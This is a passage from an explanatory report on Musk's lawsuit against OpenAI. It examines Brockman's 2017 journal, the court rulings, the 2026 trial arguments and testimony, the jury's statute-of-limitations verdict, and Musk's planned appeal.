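OpenAI also overstated Musk's position when it said he had agreed to "the exact structure OpenAI has today", in which a nonprofit controls a public benefit corporation. During the call, Sutskever said he found a nonprofit alongside a C corp less appealing than a new company bound to the mission, and Musk agreed. Musk wanted the nonprofit to survive "in some form", but the published notes don't record anyone saying it would control the company. The share table that Birchall sent Musk that month left less than 16% for everyone except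 the four founders, so the nonprofit could not have held more than that.

In the background to her January order, the judge had described the call much as Musk's lawyers did, writing that Musk "insisted throughout" that OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor". She was ruling on a motion for summary judgment, where a court must read the evidence in favour of the side opposing the motion, so this was not a finding that OpenAI's reading was wrong.

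### Brockman's journal

The other notes were more dangerous for OpenAI. Sam Brunson, who teaches nonprofit law at Loyola University Chicago, told Fortune (2026) that donors generally cannot sue a charity for changing course. But they can if they prove fraud, meaning that somebody lied to them when they gave. Musk therefore needed evidence of what his co-founders privately intended while they were reassuring him. In *Diary of OpenAI co-founder threatens trouble in looming US trial against Musk*, Swift (2026) thought Brockman's journal was likely to be a major problem for the defendants.

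In the journal entry at the centre of the dispute, dated 6 November 2017, Brockman described a meeting with Musk and talks with Altman and Sutskever about what to do next. Seven weeks earlier, Altman had written that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit, and Brockman had told Musk through Zilis that he would like to continue with it.

Musk's lawyers wrote that the co-founders "secretly had other plans" and quoted Brockman's conclusion that "we truly want the b-corp". In the longer extract OpenAI published, Sutskever said he had only "some pref" for a B-corp and could be happy in a nonprofit. Brockman ranked a B-corp with a suitable control structure first, a well-funded nonprofit second, and leaving to do their own thing third. OpenAI says Musk and his staff knew about this preference, but it published no message telling him about it.

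The lawyers then quoted Brockman's worry about claiming to be committed to the nonprofit: "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". They presented this as fretting over how to hide the plan. But the next lines suggest he was trying to avoid a false promise. In them, he drafted what he and his colleagues could say instead, which was that they had concerns and wanted to see how much money they could raise.

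This passage also weakens the claim that Altman and Brockman had given a "firm commitment" in September. If Brockman believed he had already given one, he had little reason to debate in November whether he could. OpenAI says that in October Zilis asked Brockman and Sutskever to commit by giving Musk two more board seats, agreeing not to quit for a time and signing a promise not to recruit staff away, and that they never accepted. But a donor could reasonably have taken the September messages as reassurance, and the District Court described them as reaffirming the founders' "commitment".

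Brockman's next admission is more of a problem for OpenAI. He wrote that he could not see them turning OpenAI into a for-profit "without a very nasty fight". He expected Musk to say, "correctly", that they had been dishonest about their continuing wish for a for-profit, "just without him". Musk's lawyers cut those last three words. Without them, a reader could think Brockman meant to hide the whole idea of a for-profit, which Musk knew well because he had tried to run one. The full sentence is still bad for OpenAI, because Brockman expected to exclude Musk from a plan they had once shared and thought Musk would be right to call that dishonest. A few lines earlier, he had written that "the true answer is that we want him out".

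OpenAI answered that "[n]o one ever lied to Elon". By its account, Brockman and Sutskever thought it would be deceptive to accept Musk's terms and later create a for-profit without his approval, so they did not accept the terms. They considered removing him from the board but decided against it, partly because Sutskever felt it would be morally wrong. This is a plausible reading of the passage about the lie, but it does not explain why Brockman wrote "correctly".

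The last and harshest quotation that Musk's lawyers used is Brockman's remark that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him", because converting to a B-corp without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Brockman wrote this after the meeting with Musk, which had gone well. Musk had doubted that anyone would donate the $10 billion they thought they needed, and complained that he had ended up providing 70% of the cash, but he was "super supportive" of their trying. Brockman came away with a fundraising goal and a feeling that it would be wrong to cut Musk out, so the remark is poor evidence that he was planning to do so that day, though it is better evidence that he knew what such a step would mean. OpenAI registered its capped-profit company ten months later, after Musk had resigned, and announced it in March 2019. OpenAI says it offered him shares.

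OpenAI accused Musk of leaving out context, but it left out two damaging entries from Brockman's journal. The District Court noted that in September 2017 Brockman asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He also worried that Musk's terms would ruin "the economics". Brockman was writing about a for-profit that Musk was still negotiating over, so the entries show that money mattered to him but not that he deceived anyone.

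The other entry is worse because of its timing. At the November meeting, Brockman and Sutskever had told Musk that they wanted to get more results within the nonprofit and raise money there. Days later, under the heading "our plan", Brockman wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions" and that they had been thinking "maybe we should flip to a for profit". OpenAI can say that they were still undecided and that they later tried to raise money. But Musk had just heard only about the nonprofit option, and nothing in the published record shows that they told him that week they were also considering a for-profit.

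The fraud argument is also limited, because even if the journal proves that Musk's co-founders misled him in the autumn of 2017, it cannot show that they lied to get the much larger sums he had already given. He had withheld his quarterly donation that August, and most of what he paid after November seems to have been rent.

### The arguments at trial

By the time the trial opened in April 2026, Musk's lawyers could admit that he had once favoured a for-profit and still object to the one OpenAI built. In his opening statement for Musk, Steven Molo compared OpenAI to a museum that may open a gift shop, but said "the museum store can't loot the museum and sell the Picassos", The Next Web reported. On this view, a for-profit arm was acceptable as long as it served the charity, and OpenAI broke that condition when Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023.

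The comparison to a museum and its shop fits Musk's wish to keep the nonprofit going, but it fits his 2017 plan badly. He would have owned just over half of the new company, and a museum would not normally let one donor own most of its shop.

OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told the jurors they were there "because Mr. Musk didn't get his way with OpenAI". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he argued that Musk had used his funding promises to bully the other founders and really cared about beating Google. Savitt also said there was no record of any promise that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit forever. OpenAI needed this argument too, because a donor who wanted a for-profit in 2017 could still have given money in 2016 on condition that it went to a charity. Musk's later wishes are only indirect evidence of what he and Altman had agreed earlier.

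Musk told the jury, "It is not okay to steal a charity," according to Bloomberg's *Musk Testifies He's Suing OpenAI to Stop Altman's 'Looting'* (2026). Brockman had also used the verb "steal" in his journal.

Musk's lawyers also made a legal argument that depended less on his emails. In a brief reported by MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026), they said that OpenAI and Altman had solicited his donations for a charity, and that California law therefore let him sue over misuse of those donations. If the judge accepted this, what OpenAI had asked for would matter more than what Musk had demanded in return. OpenAI replied that the argument had no legal or factual basis. In her closing argument, its lawyer Sarah Eddy said no testimony or evidence showed any restriction on Musk's gifts, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in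 Battle Over OpenAI*. She told jurors to discount his complaints because he had taken part in many of the talks about a for-profit himself.

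## What the judge and jury made of the evidence

In March 2025, Judge Gonzalez Rogers found the founders' emails too uncertain to justify an injunction, but in January 2026 she found enough in them to send the case to a jury. The jury instead decided the case on how early Musk had known about OpenAI's for-profit business. Neither the judge nor the jury ruled on what the founders had promised one another.

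### The injunction order of March 2025

Three of the four requests in Musk's motion failed for reasons unrelated to the emails. xAI said OpenAI had told investors not to fund its competitors, but xAI relied on news articles and admitted it could not offer a sworn statement from any investor. The objection to shared directors came too late, because Hoffman and Templeton had left OpenAI's board months before Musk's lawyers raised it. Musk and Zilis had no right to sue over self-dealing, since neither was still a member, director or officer of OpenAI and the attorney general had not authorized them to act.

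The US District Court for the Northern District of California had little evidence except correspondence on the remaining request, which was to stop OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit. The judge listed seven exchanges that Musk had submitted, from June 2015 to September 2017. In the first, which comes closest to an agreement, Altman described his plans, including a nonprofit "for the good of the world", and Musk answered, "Agree on all." Some of the others have little to do with OpenAI's legal form, such as one in which Musk wrote that OpenAI had to hire the best people or DeepMind would beat it.

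In the last exchange, Musk's outburst of 20 September 2017 was a reply to "Honest Thoughts", a message in which Brockman and Sutskever objected to his control of a for-profit that they had all been planning. The judge nevertheless read the outburst in his favour, as annoyance with "ostensible moves towards a profit motive".

The judge rejected OpenAI's argument that there was no evidence its founders had solicited Musk's donations subject to the commitments he described. She wrote that the emails conveyed altruistic motives and included reassurances from Altman and Brockman when they thought Musk was upset. She called the emails "highly suggestive" but weighed them against evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself. She concluded that his chance of success was a "toss-up", which was not enough for an injunction.

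She took the counter-evidence from exhibit 16 to Musk's own amended complaint. References to it in the *First Amended Complaint* (2024) show that it is an email thread from early 2018. Musk's lawyers cited its first two pages for the idea of Tesla as OpenAI's "cash cow", which they said Musk had "briefly toyed" with, and its third page for his refusal to support a public sale of digital tokens.

The December post includes Musk's email of 31 January 2018, in which he refused to support the token sale, but omits the Tesla proposal. OpenAI had already quoted that proposal, which the judge used as an example, in its March post nine months earlier, along with Musk's comment that it was "exactly right".

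Exhibit 16 was also weaker evidence than OpenAI had available. Karpathy had suggested that a car company pay for OpenAI's research, whereas in September 2017 Musk had bargained for four of the seven board seats in a new for-profit. The judge introduced the exhibit with the words "for example", so she may have had other documents in mind. But she did not mention the board email or any other message that OpenAI first published in December.

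Musk demanded in September 2017 that OpenAI continue as a nonprofit, and he endorsed the Tesla proposal more than four months later. In the complaint, his lawyers described the Tesla episode before quoting the demand, which makes the demand look like his final position.

The judge was more sympathetic to Musk on the other conditions for an injunction, provided that his gifts had created a charitable trust. Altman and Brockman had made "foundational commitments" not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves, so she saw nothing unfair in briefly keeping its corporate form unchanged. She also agreed that the public suffers irreparable harm when its money pays for a nonprofit's conversion. At the hearing on 4 February, Musk's lawyers had accepted her summary of that harm, which was that people should not get a tax deduction for giving to a nonprofit that then puts the money into a for-profit.

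Musk weakened this argument six days after the hearing. Through a lawyer, he sent OpenAI's board a letter of intent on behalf of a group of buyers, offering $97.375 billion for all of OpenAI's assets. OpenAI rejected the bid, as Bloomberg reported, and gave the letter to the court. Its lawyers argued that Musk could not oppose every transfer of the charity's assets except a transfer to himself. His lawyers called the letter "entirely irrelevant".

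The judge wrote in a footnote that the bid "does undermine the claim of irreparable harm", though she did not need to consider it because Musk had already failed to show that he was likely to win. Musk could have answered that a sale at that price would leave the charity with a fortune to spend on its mission, but his injunction request covered the transfer of "any material assets" and made no exception for a good price.

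She offered to hold a trial on the charitable-trust claim, and possibly the related contract claims, in the fall of 2025. The other claims would have to wait because she did not expect the full case to be ready until 2027 or 2028. In April 2025 she split the lawsuit into two phases, and the first went to trial a year later.

### The ruling that sent the case to trial

On 15 January 2026 the judge refused to decide the first-phase claims against OpenAI without a jury. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Opinion Allowing Elon Musk's Claims Against OpenAI to Go Forward* (2026), four claims went forward: breach of charitable trust, fraud, constructive fraud and unjust enrichment. A claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI's leaders breach their duties also went forward.

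OpenAI had argued that Musk could not enforce a trust because he gave most of his money through donor-advised funds, which are accounts run by firms such as Vanguard and Fidelity. The donor takes an immediate tax deduction, gives up ownership of the money and can then only advise on which charity should receive it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Musk could sue anyway, because he had advised the funds to pay OpenAI and they had done so.

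The next dispute was about the purpose of the gifts. Under the trust law that the judge applied, a gift for a charity's general purposes does not create a trust, but a gift for a specific purpose, such as medical research, does. Musk testified before the trial that he had attached two terms to his money, that OpenAI be open source and that it remain a nonprofit. OpenAI replied that he had only supported its general mission. The judge held that a donor's purpose can match what the charity already does, so Musk did not need a special condition like the one in the UCLA case. He still had to prove that he had attached the terms, and she left that to the trial.

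On the fraud claim, the judge thought Brockman's journal "could be read to suggest" an intention to deceive. OpenAI argued that Musk could hardly have relied on his co-founders' assurances, because he had begun to suspect in 2017 that they were tricking him. She answered that his suspicion did not settle the matter, because Altman and Brockman had then reassured him and he had kept giving money.

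The judge's account of 2017 leaves out most of what OpenAI had emphasized in the December post. She wrote that the other founders appeared to favour a for-profit affiliate while Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, and that he sent his email of 20 September "amid governance discussions". She did not mention his bid for a majority of the board or the company Birchall registered. She placed the Tesla proposal among the events of 2017, although later in the ruling she correctly dated it to February 2018. Such omissions in a summary judgment ruling do not mean she doubted the documents.

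### Testimony about 2017

On Friday 24 April, just before the trial, the judge granted Musk's request to drop his fraud claims (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*). His claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment remained. He could win these without proving that Altman and Brockman had knowingly lied to him, the point on which Brockman's journal was most useful.

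The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks, and Musk testified on three days. He and Brockman disagreed about whether his control of the 2017 company would have been temporary, and Musk's email about the board partly supports both accounts.

Altman testified that he had been concerned about Musk's attempts to gain more control. He said the founders started OpenAI partly because they "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). "Honest Thoughts" partly supports his account, though Altman also had a personal reason to resist because he was a rival for chief executive.

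Altman also accused Musk of breaking promises. He said he felt Musk had "abandoned us" and put OpenAI in a very difficult position. This helped OpenAI present the break as a dispute over power and money, with Musk as the one who left.

Musk's lawyers focused on what the others had gained. Brockman disclosed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, thirty times the sum he had wondered about in his 2017 journal. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the lawyers also said that Altman held stakes worth more than $1.65 billion in companies that later made large deals with OpenAI. One was Cerebras, the chip startup the founders had discussed merging with in July 2017. These fortunes were relevant to unjust enrichment, but they could not show what anyone had promised Musk when he donated.

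### The verdict and the time limits

On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. They took less than two hours and did not get past the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). They were an advisory jury, so the judge could have rejected their answer, but she adopted it and dismissed the claims. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding, WNYC reported in *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

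The statute of limitations, or deadline for suing, is three years for breach of charitable trust and two years for unjust enrichment, according to FindLaw. Musk filed his federal suit on 5 August 2024, so the cut-off dates were 5 August 2021 and 5 August 2022. In her January ruling on the fraud claim, which also had a three-year limit, the judge explained that Musk would be too late if he had discovered, or should have discovered, the wrong before the cut-off.

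| Date | Event | Before the cut-offs? |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | Musk negotiates over a for-profit OpenAI, then ends the talks | Both |
| 31 August 2018 | Altman sends Musk a draft term sheet for OpenAI LP, the capped-profit company | Both |
| 11 March 2019 | Musk asks Altman to make clear that he has no financial interest in OpenAI's "for-profit arm" | Both |
| July 2019 | Microsoft announces a $1 billion investment in OpenAI LP | Both |
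| September 2020 | Musk makes his last payment and writes publicly that Microsoft has "essentially captured" OpenAI | Both |
| October 2022 | Musk complains to Altman about OpenAI's $20 billion valuation | Neither |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest another $10 billion | Neither |

Knowing about the 2017 plans could not by itself make Musk's claims late, because the founders had abandoned those plans, OpenAI was still a nonprofit, and nobody had yet done what he later sued over. When OpenAI argued before the trial that the fraud claim was too old, it offered 2017 as one possible date of discovery, but it also relied on the documents from 2018 and 2019. Those documents are much better evidence of what he knew, because they concern the company that OpenAI created. The 2017 talks probably mattered as background, since Musk had negotiated the ownership of a for-profit OpenAI and would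 have understood what a term sheet for one meant.

Musk's March 2019 request was one of the documents in the December post most relevant to the verdict, because it shows that he knew more than two years before the earlier cut-off that OpenAI had a for-profit arm.

Musk answered that he had known of a for-profit arm but not how far it had taken over the charity. Some of the evidence supported him. In 2019 Altman told him that investors knew they "should never expect a profit", but the company's profit cap was above $250 billion. OpenAI also moved substantially all of its intellectual property and all its employees out of the nonprofit. The judge had found no evidence that Altman told Musk about the transfer or the details of the cap.

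Musk testified that he gradually realized what was happening in three "phases", the last beginning around 2022, The Ringer (2026) reported. That date would have made his trust claim timely, but he had to explain why the earlier phases had not been enough warning. His September 2020 remark about Microsoft was especially hard to reconcile with a discovery two years later. His account had also changed since the arguments before the January ruling, when he said he discovered the full extent of the wrongdoing in 2023.

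FindLaw reported that the jury thought Musk had known before 2021 that OpenAI was no longer a nonprofit. The jurors did not decide whether his donations had created a charitable trust, whether Altman and Brockman had breached it or enriched themselves unjustly, or whether anyone had misled him. They also did not decide whether Musk had demanded control of a for-profit in 2017, so the verdict ended his claims without confirming OpenAI's account of that year.

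### Musk's response and the appeal

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He wrote on X that letting the decision stand would create "a precedent to loot charities", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. In court, his lawyer had only reserved the right to appeal, Fortune (2026) reported. Musk had not yet filed the appeal when The Decoder (2026) updated its report on 19 May.

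The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he also accused the judge of using the jury as a "fig leaf". Her earlier rulings make that accusation hard to support. She had twice accepted his right to sue as a donor, and in January she had refused to dismiss his fraud claim as too old. Both sides had also agreed in advance to the verdict form, which put the question of the time limit first.

According to Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, law professor Shubha Ghosh thought an appeal on this ground would rarely be possible because the rule is usually clear. An appeal would also be difficult for Musk because when he learned enough to sue is largely a question of fact, and appeals courts generally overturn a trial court's findings of fact only if they are clearly wrong.
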